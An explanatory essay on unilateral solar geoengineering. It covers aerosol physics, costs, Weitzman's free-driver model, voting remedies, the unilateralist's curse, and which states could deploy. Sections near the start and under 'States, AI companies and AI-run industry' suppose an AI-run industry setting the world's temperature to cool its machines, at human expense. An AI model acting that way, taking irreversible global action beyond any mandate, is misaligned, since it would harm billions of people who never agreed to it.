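# Unilateral solar geoengineering and the free-driver problem as a precedent for AI actors changing the climate

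## What solar geoengineering is and why one actor might control it

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), is the deliberate reflection of a little extra sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. *Facts and Myths*, from the information site SRM360, notes that small outdoor experiments have taken place but nobody has begun a large deployment. The most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would spread tiny reflective particles through the upper atmosphere. By most estimates, SAI would cost so little compared with the harm from warming that one rich country could pay for it alone, and whoever ran the aircraft would set the temperature for everyone else.

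Scholars have argued for years over whether a single state could set the world's temperature through solar geoengineering, and whether it would want to. If a state could, perhaps a company that builds AI could too, or an AI-run industry of mines, factories and data centres. Such an industry might have reason to cool the planet, because computers are cheaper to cool in cold air.

### How particles in the stratosphere cool the planet

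The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest. It gives off heat as infrared radiation, and over the long run the energy absorbed and the energy emitted roughly balance. Greenhouse gases upset this balance by trapping some of the outgoing infrared. Climate scientists measure the effect as radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, estimates in *Solar radiation modification* (2025) that the rise in carbon dioxide since pre-industrial times has caused a forcing of about 2.3 watts per square metre. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) slightly reduces incoming sunlight but does not release the heat that greenhouse gases trap.

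Modellers usually assume that the aircraft would release sulphur dioxide gas into the stratosphere, which begins about 8 km up at high latitudes and about 20 km up in the tropics. Over roughly a month the gas turns into sulphate particles small enough to scatter sunlight well, and within a few months winds spread them around the hemisphere. The particles last one to two years in the stratosphere, whereas clouds and rain would clear them out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks. Because they eventually fall, the aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as anyone wants the cooling.

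The best evidence outside computer models comes from volcanoes. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw around 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas formed sulphate particles, which cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.3°C at the peak. The cooling faded over a few years.

Pinatubo is a poor guide to the size of the effect, though, because it was a single pulse and oceans respond slowly. According to a Royal Society briefing, only about half of the full temperature response to a sustained forcing arrives within ten years, so most of Pinatubo's particles had fallen before the sea could cool much. A steady supply would produce more cooling with less material each year. The same briefing estimates that 1°C of cooling would take around 1,800 take-offs a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, which is nearly three times the daily take-offs at London Heathrow. That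 comes to just under 10 million tonnes a year, or about two-thirds of a Pinatubo.

Larger doses of sulphur bring diminishing returns because they make bigger particles, which scatter light less efficiently and sink sooner. Simulations suggest that this loss of efficiency may become significant somewhere above 10 to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. In an interview with Roberts (2026), *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, Dakota Gruener of the research organisation Reflective described a factor-of-two disagreement over basic aerosol behaviour. Any estimate of the tonnes or dollars needed per degree of cooling is therefore uncertain by at least that much.

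The effects also depend on where the particles are injected. Particles released in one hemisphere mostly stay there, and SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (2024) reports a robust finding from climate models that cooling only one hemisphere pushes the tropical rain belt towards the other. Injection at the equator alone would reduce rainfall around the equator. In models, cooling is more even when particles are injected on both sides of the equator, for instance at 30° north and 30° south. An operator acting alone could reach the global average temperature it wanted and still seriously disrupt rainfall in countries that had no part in the decision.

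### What SAI leaves untouched, and what happens if it stops

SAI masks warming without reducing the gases that cause it, so carbon dioxide would continue to dissolve into the sea and acidify it. Average global rainfall would fall, and by more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling. Some regions could have worse changes in rainfall than they would without SAI, and the Royal Society concludes that current models cannot reliably predict which ones. It considers solar geoengineering at best a supplement to emission cuts.

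Solar geoengineering is also dangerous to stop, because the particles fall out of the air within a couple of years, while about a fifth of any pulse of carbon dioxide remains after a thousand years. Suppose a programme masked 1°C of warming for several decades while emissions continued, and then the flights stopped. More than half of the masked warming would return within the first decade, and nearly all of it within one or two decades. The world would warm by over half a degree in ten years, whereas the first 1.24°C of warming took more than a century. Researchers call this termination shock. Ecosystems that might have adapted to the same warming over a century could not adapt at that speed.

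Termination shock also affects who controls the climate. Once a large programme has run for some time, other countries depend on its operator to continue, even if they objected to its starting. The operator has taken on a commitment that could last many decades or even centuries. Nobody can know the length at the outset, because it depends on future emissions and how sensitive the climate turns out to be.

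### What a degree of cooling costs

*The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) gives the most cited estimate, about $18 billion a year, in 2020 dollars, for each degree Celsius of warming avoided. It assumes a programme that starts in 2035 and uses three successive generations of purpose-built tanker aircraft flying to about 20 km. The first generation carries sulphates, and the later ones carry a better aerosol that nobody has yet chosen. The total cost varies tenfold between Smith's scenarios, depending on how much warming must be offset, but the cost per degree changes little. The Royal Society's review gives a similar estimate, which Particle.news' *Royal Society Says Coordinated Sun‑Dimming Could Cool Earth* summarises as roughly 1°C of cooling from 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, for a sum in the low tens of billions of dollars.

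The cost also depends on altitude. Flying at 25 km makes the particles more effective but costs at least three times as much per tonne. Physics World reports that Smith and colleagues compared five ways of reaching that height and found that the cheapest would cost about $71 billion a year for 1°C of cooling, which is worse value than staying at 20 km. Flying lower might avoid the need for new aircraft. In *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, Duffey, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2025) simulated injection far from the equator, where the stratosphere is lower, and judged it plausible with existing large jets. But particles released near the poles do not last as long, so each tonne produces less cooling.

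Much lower figures also circulate, but most of them do not measure the cost per degree of cooling. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs*, estimated an average of $2.25 billion a year, but this is a start-up cost, covering the first 15 years of a programme that begins with about 4,000 flights and adds another 4,000 each year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* gives $2.5 billion a year as the top of its range, which is also not a cost per degree. By contrast, *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* warns that published estimates are few and tend to be optimistic, and calculates that 2 watts per square metre of cooling, a little less than carbon dioxide's forcing so far, could cost $100 billion a year. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than tens of billions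 of dollars a year.

Smith's $18 billion is small compared with estimates of climate damage. The United Nations' 2025 assessment of disaster risk, which *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* quotes, put direct losses from climate-related disasters at $180–200 billion a year over 2001–2020, and at more than $2.3 trillion a year with indirect and ecosystem costs included. The World Economic Forum's figure for unmitigated climate change, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences repeats, is $3.1 trillion a year by 2050. Smith's figure is about a tenth of the direct losses and under 1% of either larger sum. The comparison is rough, though the gap would remain wide even after considerable correction. Some of those storms and droughts would have struck without warming, and a degree of cooling would not prevent all the others.

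The cost of cutting emissions is harder to set beside these figures, because no single annual bill exists for it. A comparison by the ton appeared in November 2026, when Pietro Andreoni and David Keith published a study in *Nature Climate Change*. They estimated the full cost of using SAI to cancel the warming from one extra ton of greenhouse gas, and counted deaths from sulphur pollution and the risk that future governments would abandon the job halfway. As CSEi's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* reports, offsetting a ton of methane came to around $2,000, which was cheaper than most ways of cutting methane directly. (CSEi is the University of Chicago's climate engineering initiative, and Keith directs it.)

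For carbon dioxide, the usual estimate was only about $10 a ton, but it rose more than a hundredfold in some bad scenarios and depends heavily on how much weight one gives to costs that fall centuries from now. Keith called it "laughably unrealistic" to expect governments to keep spraying for a millennium. The low price of SAI therefore covers only near-term cooling. SAI will be very attractive to someone who wants a cooler planet for the next thirty years and does not much mind what follows.

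These direct costs leave out most of the harm to other people. *The social costs of solar radiation management* estimates the side effects of SAI at between $0 and $809 billion a year. That range is too wide to be much use for planning, but its upper end is about 45 times Smith's estimate for a degree of cooling. An operator that cares only about its own budget has no reason to count these side effects, because it pays for the aircraft but not for the harm to people living under the altered sky.

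### Free riders and free drivers

Economists use the idea of a free rider, someone who waits for others to pay for a shared benefit, to explain why countries cut emissions too slowly. The country that acts bears the cost, while the whole world shares the gain. Four people sharing a badly insulated house face the same problem. Insulating the roof would make every room cooler in summer, but it costs thousands, and whoever pays gets only a quarter of the benefit. Each person waits for someone else to go first, so the roof never gets insulated.

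Now suppose the house has an air conditioner that costs pennies to run, with one dial in the hall. Three of the housemates would like 22°C and the fourth would like 16°C. The fourth turns the dial down without needing the others' money or agreement, and the other three are too cold. The house now gets too much cooling, whereas it got too little with the roof. The fourth housemate is a free driver, an actor that can cheaply set a shared condition at the level it prefers and so impose it on everyone.

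Gernot Wagner recounts in *Geoengineering* that he and the economist Martin Weitzman coined the term "free driver" in a magazine essay, and he traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate in economics. Weitzman later developed it into a formal model in which the actor wanting the most cooling sets the temperature. Wagner concedes that "free" is a slight exaggeration, since an operator would also have to pay to monitor and steer the programme, and would run large risks. SRM360 objects more strongly that the idealised picture leaves out how other countries might respond, from trade sanctions to military strikes. The main dispute about free drivers is how far great powers could counteract or punish one another's attempts to cool the climate.

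### States, AI companies and AI-run industry

In nearly all of this literature, the actor is a state. A state can tax, command an air force and negotiate with its rivals, and it wants a particular climate because of the people, farms and coasts on its territory. Only a handful of states could build the aircraft. But interest is spreading beyond governments. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) argues that both states and the private sector are increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

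Whether a company could do it alone is less clear, and experts disagree. Smith wrote in 2020 that a programme with substantial effect would be well beyond the means of individuals, other non-state actors and small states. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) cited that paper but called the cost "potentially" within the budgets of the largest corporations and wealthiest individuals. Horton, writing for SRM360, nonetheless holds that companies lack the economic, technical and political capacity to do it. Technical and political capacity probably matter more than money. A very rich company might be able to pay for a year of flights but still be unable to obtain hundreds of special aircraft, or to keep them flying despite government objections.

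Private firms are nowhere near that scale. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) reports that Stardust Solutions, a startup developing its own reflective particle, has raised $60 million and means to sell its technology to governments, which would make it a supplier to a free driver. Atmos' *With Geoengineering, a Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* puts reported investment in such technology at more than $100 million, well under 1% of what Smith's programme would spend in one year for one degree of cooling. Small firms could matter in other ways. Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider whether non-state groups might cool the planet with large numbers of small high-altitude balloons. Some founders are willing to go first. Luke Iseman, of the startup Make Sunsets, said in Noema's *Inside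 Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

A company that builds AI would differ from these private actors. If it were among the largest corporations, it might have the money, and if it ran many data centres, it would have a commercial interest in temperature that a particle startup lacks. But it would still be owned and directed by people who live in the same climate as everyone else and answer to some country's courts and police.

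In an AI-run industry, AI systems would make most of the decisions: where to build, what to buy, how much power to use, and possibly what outdoor temperature suits the machinery. The industry might or might not have human owners. This matters for the free-driver argument, in which the outcome depends on the most extreme preference among those able to act rather than the average. Every state's preferred temperature lies within the range that its people and crops can stand. Because machines do not farm, an industry that weighed only their needs could prefer a climate well outside that range. No such industry exists on a large scale today, and few people have written about how one would affect the climate, so the case for worrying about it must rest on reasoning from the economics of states and the physical needs of computers.

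## The view that the actor wanting most cooling sets the temperature

The free-driver argument grew out of a more hopeful one in Schelling's *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering* (1996). Cutting emissions means changing how billions of people use energy, which requires regulation in every country. Schelling observed that a stratospheric programme could work without these changes or universal participation, so governments would only have to settle "what to do, how much to do, and who is to pay for it". He thought this might immensely simplify climate policy, because governments already know how to share costs.

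Although the low price of solar geoengineering makes it easier to settle who pays, it makes it harder to settle how much to do, because a country that wants more than the agreed amount can afford to exceed it.

### When acting alone pays

In *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, Barrett (2007) gave a simple test for whether anyone would act alone, which is whether the country that gains most from a programme would gain more than its full cost. If so, that country would rather pay the whole bill than go without, so somebody will probably go ahead. It might be a different country, since any country whose own benefit exceeds the cost would act if nobody else did. If no single country's benefit covers the cost, several could still pool their money, but doing nothing is also stable because none of them would start alone.

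Barrett used the United States to illustrate the temptation to act alone. An estimate from 2000 put the country's losses from climate change at $82 billion in present value, or about $2.5 billion a year. Barrett quoted cost estimates for geoengineering of $1 billion to $8 billion a year, so geoengineering would have cost the United States less than those losses only at the low end of the range.

Estimates of damage have since risen far more than estimates of cost. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) uses round figures of $10 trillion a year for worldwide climate damage and $10–20 billion a year for a full-scale programme. Even if cooling prevented only half of the damage, a country that suffered more than 0.4% of the worldwide total would gain by paying for the whole programme. Damage estimates vary enormously, but they would have to be too high by a very large factor for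 no country to gain by paying alone.

Barrett also expected a programme to last once it had begun. The climatologist Michael MacCracken doubted that a coalition could keep supporting a project for decades if the typical citizen saw no benefit from it. Barrett replied that the climate would respond very quickly if the flights stopped, so any country with a reason to join at the start would have at least as strong a reason to continue. The same reasoning makes promises to use geoengineering only temporarily less credible. If it proved benign, countries would feel less pressure to cut the emissions that made it necessary.

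Barrett therefore thought the hard question was who should decide, and offered two precedents. Twenty European states built the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, with four partner countries and without consulting the rest of the world, although a few people feared it might destroy the Earth. Governments handled the last known stocks of smallpox virus more inclusively. Only two laboratories held them, one in the United States and one in Russia, but the World Health Organization polled all 190 of its members in 1998, and its assembly agreed on a compromise the following year. Barrett judged that geoengineering was closer to the collider, since no institution set rules for what a country could do. Even the smallpox case is only mildly encouraging, because the two countries that held the virus kept it although 74 countries wanted it destroyed.

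### Weitzman's model

Barrett's test shows whether somebody would start, but not how much cooling the world would get. Weitzman answered the second question with a formal model in a working paper, *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2012), and its journal version, Weitzman (2015). The paper describes a future in which warming has badly frightened some governments while much of the world still fears geoengineering. Weitzman coined the word "gob" for something that is good for some people and bad for others, depending on how much of it there is.

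Each nation i has a preferred amount of geoengineering, xᵢ, but the whole world gets a single amount, y. Weitzman suggests measuring these amounts in sulphate, though degrees of cooling work equally well. Each citizen of nation i suffers a loss of λ(y − xᵢ) if y is higher than xᵢ, and (1 − λ)(xᵢ − y) if y is lower. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how bad too much geoengineering is relative to too little.

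At λ = ½, overshooting by a degree is as bad as falling short by a degree. Weitzman assumes a higher value because overdoing a risky technology is probably worse than underdoing it, much as convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. He allows that underdoing it could be worse in some scenarios, and a country close to lethal heat might well think it is.

Nations in the model can add geoengineering at no cost, and none can remove what another has added. From any starting level y, a nation that prefers more adds more, and this continues until no nation wants a further increase. The final level is the highest of all the preferred levels, which Weitzman writes as ỹ = max xᵢ. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no nation can do better by changing only its own action. The nations that want less already contribute nothing, so they cannot lower the total. Only the nation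 with the highest preference gets the level it wants, and Weitzman calls it the dominant free driver.

Hartzmark and Shue's recent version of the argument extends it to threats. Other countries might run a modest programme themselves, hoping to forestall one by a desperate, vulnerable country. Hartzmark and Shue argue that a modest programme would not be credible, because the vulnerable country would add to it until the temperature fell to a level it could tolerate, which they set at 2°C of warming for illustration. Knowing this, the other countries might run the larger programme themselves, and the vulnerable country, as the free driver, would have set the temperature without running a programme of its own.

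On this account, the most likely candidates are countries around the Indus and Ganges basins and the Persian Gulf. Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity, and at 35°C even healthy people resting in the shade may die. Parts of these regions have already come close to that level. A government that expects mass deaths from heat may not care much about sanctions. This is the most persuasive part of the free-driver case because it explains why a state might act despite strong opposition. However, it applies only to states under extreme pressure, and no study has identified the temperature at which such a state would act.

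### Five actors and one dial

Suppose five actors with equal populations prefer 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3°C of cooling. Under free driving the world gets 3°C, which is at least twice what any of the other four wants and could harm them.

If each actor's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, large gaps hurt disproportionately. At 3°C of cooling, the losses are 9, 6.25, 4, 2.25 and 0, for a total of 21.5. The total is 12.5 with no cooling and 5.3 with 1.2°C of cooling, the average of the five preferences. The free-driver result is therefore much worse for the group than having no geoengineering, even though four of the five actors want some cooling.

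That ranking depends on how much more cooling the most extreme actor wants than the others. If the fifth actor wanted 2°C instead of 3°C, free driving and no cooling would be equally bad, with a total of 7.5 each. If it wanted less than 2°C, the group would be better off with a free driver than with no cooling, a possibility Weitzman also notes. The harm from free driving grows quickly as the fifth actor wants more cooling. If it wanted 6°C, as an industry that cared only about cooling its machines conceivably might, the total would be 111.5.

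### Why a supermajority vote can do better

Weitzman's remedy is a vote with an unusual threshold. To see where it comes from, let a be the loss per degree from too little cooling and b the loss per degree from too much, the same for every voter. Now raise the cooling by a tiny amount. Everyone who wanted more gains a, and everyone else loses b. If s is the share of voters who wanted more, the change helps the group as a whole when

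s × a > (1 − s) × b, or s > b/(a + b).

Cooling should therefore rise only while the fraction of voters who want more exceeds b/(a + b), which Weitzman writes as λ. The threshold is one half, as in ordinary majority voting, if overshooting and falling short are equally bad, and 75% if overshooting is three times as bad. Weitzman's main theorem is that the level chosen by voting under this threshold is the one that minimises the world's total loss.

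In the five-actor example with b = 3a, four of the five actors (80%) want more than zero cooling, so it rises to 0.5°C. At that point only three (60%) want more, which is too few to raise it further. Reducing it would take only 25% support, but just one actor (20%) wants less, so cooling stays at 0.5°C.

The table compares the outcomes under both ways of counting losses. The last column uses Weitzman's linear losses, in units of a.

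| Cooling | How the world arrives there | Total squared loss | Total linear loss, b = 3a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | No programme | 12.5 | 6 |
| 0.5°C | 75% vote | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| 1°C | Simple majority vote | 5.5 | 7 |
| 1.2°C | Average of preferences | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 3°C | Free driver | 21.5 | 27 |

With linear losses, the 75% rule gives the lowest total loss, though it is only slightly better than having no programme. Nearly all of its value comes from preventing the 3°C outcome. With squared losses, the average does better. The best rule therefore depends on how harm grows with the size of the error, which nobody has measured.

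Voting has an advantage over averaging that the table does not show. If the world averaged the stated preferences, the fifth actor could claim to want 12°C of cooling and pull the average up to the 3°C it really wants. Under the 75% rule, exaggerating would gain it nothing, because the vote counts only whether an actor wants more cooling. This also protects the group from sincere but extreme preferences, since the result would stay at 0.5°C even if the fifth actor really wanted 6°C.

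Weitzman proposes an assembly in which each country's votes reflect its population. Raising the level of geoengineering would require three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it would require one-quarter. He admits that the three-quarters threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests four-fifths for more cautious people and two-thirds for less cautious ones. He thinks this system might be slightly easier to negotiate than an emissions treaty, because countries would not first have to agree on who pays what.

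The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that a degree of error hurts everyone equally. Suppose the actor that wants 3°C faces mass deaths from heat and suffers ten times as much as the others from each degree of missing cooling. The best joint outcome is then 1.5°C, with a total linear loss of 24. The 75% vote still stops at 0.5°C, for a total loss of 28, because votes don't reflect how strongly people feel. The free-driver result of 3°C gives a loss of 27, slightly better than the vote. The countries with the strongest reason to act alone are probably in this position, so it may be wrong to treat free driving as a plain abuse in the cases that matter most.

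Another difficulty is that the actor the rule most needs to bind has the least reason to join. In the original example, the fifth actor gets what it wants by acting alone, but gets 2.5°C less cooling than it wants if it submits to the vote. Finus and Furini (2022) object that Weitzman does not explain how countries would come to agree on the rule, or what they could do about those that stayed out. Weitzman acknowledges that he has no good answer and calls his own proposal naïve.

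### The unilateralist's curse

Actors who all want the same thing could also do too much geoengineering. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of twenty nations, each able to cool the planet with sulphates and each trying to judge whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen conclude that it would not, but one concludes that it would and goes ahead.

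Suppose cooling would do more harm than good, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly believing the opposite. If their errors are independent, the chance that all N judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one makes the mistake and acts on it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 5% chance of error each, this is 40% for ten actors and 64% for twenty.

The risk is greatest for mildly harmful projects, because someone nearly always misjudges them, whereas few would misjudge an obviously disastrous one. The risk also depends on whether the actors' errors are independent. If all ten relied on one climate model and shared its errors completely, the chance that at least one would misjudge the project would be 5% instead of 40%.

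The unilateralist's curse and the free-driver problem are easy to confuse because both end with one actor imposing cooling on everybody. The curse comes from errors among actors who share values, whereas the free-driver problem can arise without anyone being mistaken. The five actors in the example could share a perfect climate model, and the fifth would still want 3°C.

The difference affects which remedies work. Actors under the curse want to avoid the mistake, so they can pool their evidence or hold a majority vote and willingly accept the result. An actor can also correct itself alone. If it is inclined to go ahead but everyone else has held back, it can reason that it has probably overestimated the benefits. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, four such actors do best if each proceeds only when its estimate of the benefit exceeds zero by one standard deviation of the error. These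 remedies don't restrain a free driver, which may know that its preference is unusual and see no reason to give it up.

Every additional actor that could deploy makes the curse worse, but it makes free driving worse only if it wants more cooling than all the others. A real decision could easily involve both problems, since a government whose people are dying of heat would want more cooling than most and might also be too quick to believe that cooling is safe.

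Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, because dissidents have often brought about progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, takes up that concession, as its title suggests. The point is somewhat persuasive for scientific research and whistleblowing. It seems weaker for SAI, because people cannot opt out of a change in the world's temperature the way they can ignore or later reject a mistaken idea.

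### Why a coalition might keep others out

A small country acting alone might provoke a response from stronger ones, so several countries might act together. The constant difficulty with emissions treaties is getting enough countries to take part. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, found that solar geoengineering instead gives coalitions an incentive to exclude countries. Using regional results from climate models, they simulated a game in which coalitions set a global thermostat. Members did best in the smallest coalition powerful enough to deploy.

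The reason is that a new member of a geoengineering coalition brings money that the others hardly need and a preference that they would have to accommodate. Suppose, in the five-actor example, that the three actors wanting the most cooling form a coalition and choose the average of their preferences, 1.83°C. Their combined squared loss is about 2.2. If they admit the other two, the average falls to 1.2°C and the loss of the original three rises to 3.4, so as a group they would rather exclude them. But the actor that wants 1°C would do better in the wider group, so an exclusive coalition may be harder to hold together than its total gains suggest.

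The practical importance of the result is uncertain. Rickels, Quaas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Turning the Global Thermostat* that coalitions in the 2013 study had to represent at least half of the world's population or GDP, and that the gains from excluding other countries were small. The 2013 study also assumed that every country's ideal climate is today's. That makes countries' preferences more alike than they probably are, and leaves out any country that would welcome some warming.

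### How far the assumptions hold

Weitzman's result holds only if cooling is nearly free and controlled by a single setting, and if no one retaliates or makes side payments. Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2016), in *Solar geoengineering*, wrote that economists' thinking about the technology had gone "from incredible to inevitable and half-way back". Much of the move back came from examining assumptions like these more closely.

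Rickels and colleagues provide the best test of the assumption that cost is near zero. They estimated how temperature and rainfall affect economic output across the world, then asked which countries would gain from deploying alone. They assumed a cost of $45 billion a year for each watt per square metre, which is close to the higher estimates published since. In both 2050 and 2060, only nine countries, including India and Brazil, would find it worthwhile to start alone and to cool beyond the level that maximises world output. Most countries, about 116, would be free riders that would like more cooling but would not pay for it, and between 42 and 47 would lose from any cooling.

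This weakens the claim that almost anyone could be the free driver, but it does not refute the argument, which requires only one such actor. If cooling costs significant money, the temperature depends on the most extreme preference among those able to pay, and the actor paying would stop somewhat short of its ideal. The same study also gives a reason to expect that actor to want much more cooling than others do. Output in its data peaks at an average temperature of about 14°C, so hot countries might gain from cooling the planet well beyond cancelling global warming.

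Countries' preferences can also change over time. For the United States, the level of cooling that maximises world output would be slightly too high in 2050 and about right in 2060. The preferences of the hottest and coldest countries change much less, so the likely free drivers are fairly predictable.

Treating SAI as a single dial is a bigger simplification. In the climate simulations behind Rickels and colleagues' study, SAI cools all land, though by different amounts, and it reduces rainfall in about 70% of the grid cells and increases it in the others. The effects also depend on the latitude of injection. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, by Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, models coalitions of up to four countries that choose this latitude. In its preliminary results from 1,833 scenarios, world losses in 2100 depend mainly on which great powers belong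 to the coalition and how far its people live from the equator. Coalitions centred near the equator produce the best results for the world as a whole.

The rule that the highest preference wins does not fully describe the outcome when a free driver can choose where the cooling falls as well as how much there is. If aerosol injections in one hemisphere caused a country's rains to fail, that country could respond with injections in the other, and the total cooling might then exceed what either side wanted. The simple model could therefore underestimate the danger as well as overestimate it.

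Weitzman assumes that nobody can cancel the cooling, and says that the outcome would be undefined if everyone could do so freely. Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2018), in *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering*, ask whether the threat of cancellation would restrain a free driver. In the model used in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022), opposing efforts leave the temperature almost unchanged.

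Payments could in principle solve the problem. In the five-actor example with squared losses, moving from 3°C to 1.2°C raises the fifth actor's loss by 3.24 and reduces the other four's combined loss by 19.44. The four could compensate the fifth several times over and still be better off. But each of the four would prefer the other three to pay, which brings back the free-rider problem. The prospect of compensation would also give actors a reason to exaggerate their wish for cooling, or to build a fleet of aircraft in order to be paid not to use it.

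An actor could threaten to cool the planet to get something other than money. Millard-Ball (2012) argued that a desperate island state might use such a threat to push larger countries into cutting their emissions. Rickels and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible, because small islands would gain too little to cover the cost. However, their figures leave out catastrophes, including the loss of an island's whole territory, which would make it desperate enough to act.

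To deal with exaggeration, Rickels and colleagues consider a scheme in which each country compensates the others for the cost that its preferences impose on them. Every country would then do best by stating its true preference, and would still gain from taking part. But they calculate that gain by comparing joining with letting the remaining countries decide. A free driver could also act alone, so the payments would have to make joining better for it than that option too.

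## The view that costs and rival powers restrain any single actor

In the free-driver model, the actor that wants the most cooling can start alone and continue whatever the others think. Joshua Horton, a political scientist at Harvard, argued instead in a 2011 article, *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, that the pressures on states favour cooperation. He has since developed the argument with Wake Smith, who studies the aircraft needed for deployment, and the physicist David Keith.

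The simplest version of the argument is that a government acting alone would risk more than it stood to gain. Writing for SRM360, Horton points out that the benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to appear and go to the whole world, while the penalties would come at once and fall only on the deploying state. Those penalties might include diplomatic isolation, trade or financial sanctions, and even military strikes. Horton expects a rational government to look for partners or seek a global agreement instead.

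A country that pays for cooling gains just as much from it when other countries benefit too, so shared benefits are not in themselves a reason to hold back. Only the penalties could outweigh a large national gain, and they would have to be severe and fairly certain. The argument therefore depends on who could deploy solar geoengineering and on whether anyone could and would punish them.

### Who could build and fly the fleet

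*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* examines which actors could make the planet 1°C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be, without substantial help and against strong opposition. This would require cooling of about 0.5°C a decade, more than twice the current rate of warming. Horton, Smith and Keith do not think such a programme would be sensible, but they study it because some influential commentators have considered something similar. In an online discussion of the article, *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering* (2025), Horton accepted that they may have overstated the programme's risks, which would make the scenario more relevant to policy.

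The programme would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulphur a year, or twice that weight of sulphur dioxide. Sulphur is cheap and available around the world. Lifting it into the stratosphere would be harder, especially over the tropics or subtropics, where the stratosphere begins highest and the particles would spread most widely. This would require aircraft that can carry heavy loads and run their engines for long periods in very thin air, and none exists. The fleet would need between just under a hundred and several hundred of these aircraft, with more than twice as many engines.

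According to the paper, only established aerospace companies could design and build these machines, such as Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and COMAC for airframes, and General Electric, Rolls-Royce and Safran for engines. On this basis, the paper lists ten capable states: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil.

Ten states may be too many, because the list includes any state with a leading maker of either airframes or engines. A state with only one of these would need a foreign supplier, whose government could refuse to help. Only the United States, France, Germany, Russia and China have both. Canada, India and Brazil are listed only for airframes, and the United Kingdom and Japan only for engines. Smith acknowledged in the online discussion that engines are the rarer capability and that an earlier draft had treated the two separately.

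Airbases are less of an obstacle. A programme that cooled both hemispheres would need bases in the tropics or subtropics on each side of the equator. Six of the ten states already have access to such bases through their own territory, military bases abroad or investments in other countries' infrastructure. India may be close enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada have no access today but might obtain it through their wealth and influence.

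*Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* concludes that there may be fewer ways to run a "low-risk" programme than the literature suggests, particularly if the programme uses solid particles instead of sulphates.

A large programme also could not stay secret. Even in its modest first year, the programme that Smith and Wagner costed in 2018 involved 4,000 flights by airliner-sized aircraft at unusual heights in both hemispheres. In Physics World's *Could an anti-global warming atmospheric spraying program really work?*, Smith says that other countries would detect this much activity and could then deter it.

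### Why aerospace companies would not defy their governments

Horton, Smith and Keith think it very unlikely that a company would avoid these limits by building the aircraft on its own initiative. Governments treat aerospace companies as strategic assets and part of the defence industry, and the companies depend on governments for orders, finance and political support. A manufacturer would therefore need at least its government's tacit approval before developing the aircraft, and would almost certainly build it if the government asked.

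The same reasoning applies to a "greenfinger", a very rich individual who decides to cool the planet. That person would have to pay a manufacturer that answers to its home government. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, likewise reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the Earth's temperature.

The argument is strong for today's aerospace industry, but it assumes that there are few manufacturers and that they need government customers. Horton, Smith and Keith admit in a footnote that unforeseen technology might allow others to build suitable aircraft, in which case their analysis might not apply. The argument would also be weaker for a company that earned its money elsewhere and could make its own engines.

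### Why only two states could proceed against strong opposition

A state that could build the fleet would still have to withstand pressure from others. Horton, Smith and Keith argue that only the United States and China could withstand it, because they are now far more powerful than any other state. In 2023, measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion and the American economy about $27 trillion. India came third with less than half of China's total. The United States spent $916 billion on defence, China $296 billion and Russia $109 billion.

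The economic figures support the claim better than the military ones do, because China's defence budget is closer to Russia's than to America's. But a state resisting sanctions would need markets, finance and supplies as well as weapons, and China is well ahead of every country except the United States in most of these.

India shows how a lesser power might be stopped. Its large pharmaceutical industry relies on ingredients from China, which could cut off the supply with little harm to itself. India's armed forces depend on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. India's digital systems are also vulnerable to American and Chinese cyberattacks. Horton and colleagues conclude that India almost certainly could not carry out the programme if both superpowers opposed it.

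If rival powers can restrain any single actor, some of the most likely free drivers could not act without a superpower's consent. These are hot countries such as India, which have the strongest reasons to cool the planet beyond what others want.

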